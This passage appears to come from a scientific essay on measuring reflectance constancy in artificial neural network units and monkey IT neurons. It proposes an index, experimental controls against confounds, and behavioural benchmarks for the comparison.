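The index is 1 for a unit that depends only on the object's property and −1 for one that depends only on the image feature. If a unit's response is 10 for white paper in the shade, 12 for white paper in the sun and 4 for grey paper in the sun, A is 2, B is 6 and the index is 0.5. If both A and B are 0, the unit depends on neither and the index is undefined.

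The second half of the test must hold only one feature of the image fixed, because no system could distinguish two objects from identical images. The scenes therefore have to contain clues to the lighting, distance or tilt, and these clues should vary. If white paper always lay beside grey paper, a unit could pass by responding to the 4-to-1 ratio of the light they reflect. Experimenters can detect this by sometimes placing the white paper on black and by including a white sheet that is partly in shadow.

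Even if single units have a low index, a layer may still encode reflectance in a combination of units, many of which also respond to luminance. Researchers can test for this by fitting a weighted sum of the units to some objects and lighting conditions, then calculating the index for new ones. Otherwise, the fitted weights might only reflect how particular pictures look.

A layer's constancy might be unrelated to its match to the brain, because the units that predict IT might not be the ones that show constancy. To test the argument from IT scores, researchers should therefore also fit the encoding model to IT responses to ordinary photographs, keep its weights fixed, and calculate the index for the responses it predicts. They can then compare this index with the one for the recorded neurons.

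The passing score should be what a monkey or a person achieves, since human constancy is imperfect. Monkeys could choose which of two papers matches a sample seen under a different light while electrodes record from IT. If the monkeys pass but their IT neurons fail, the second premise is wrong for reflectance, and even a perfect match to IT would give no reason to think that a network represents reflectance.
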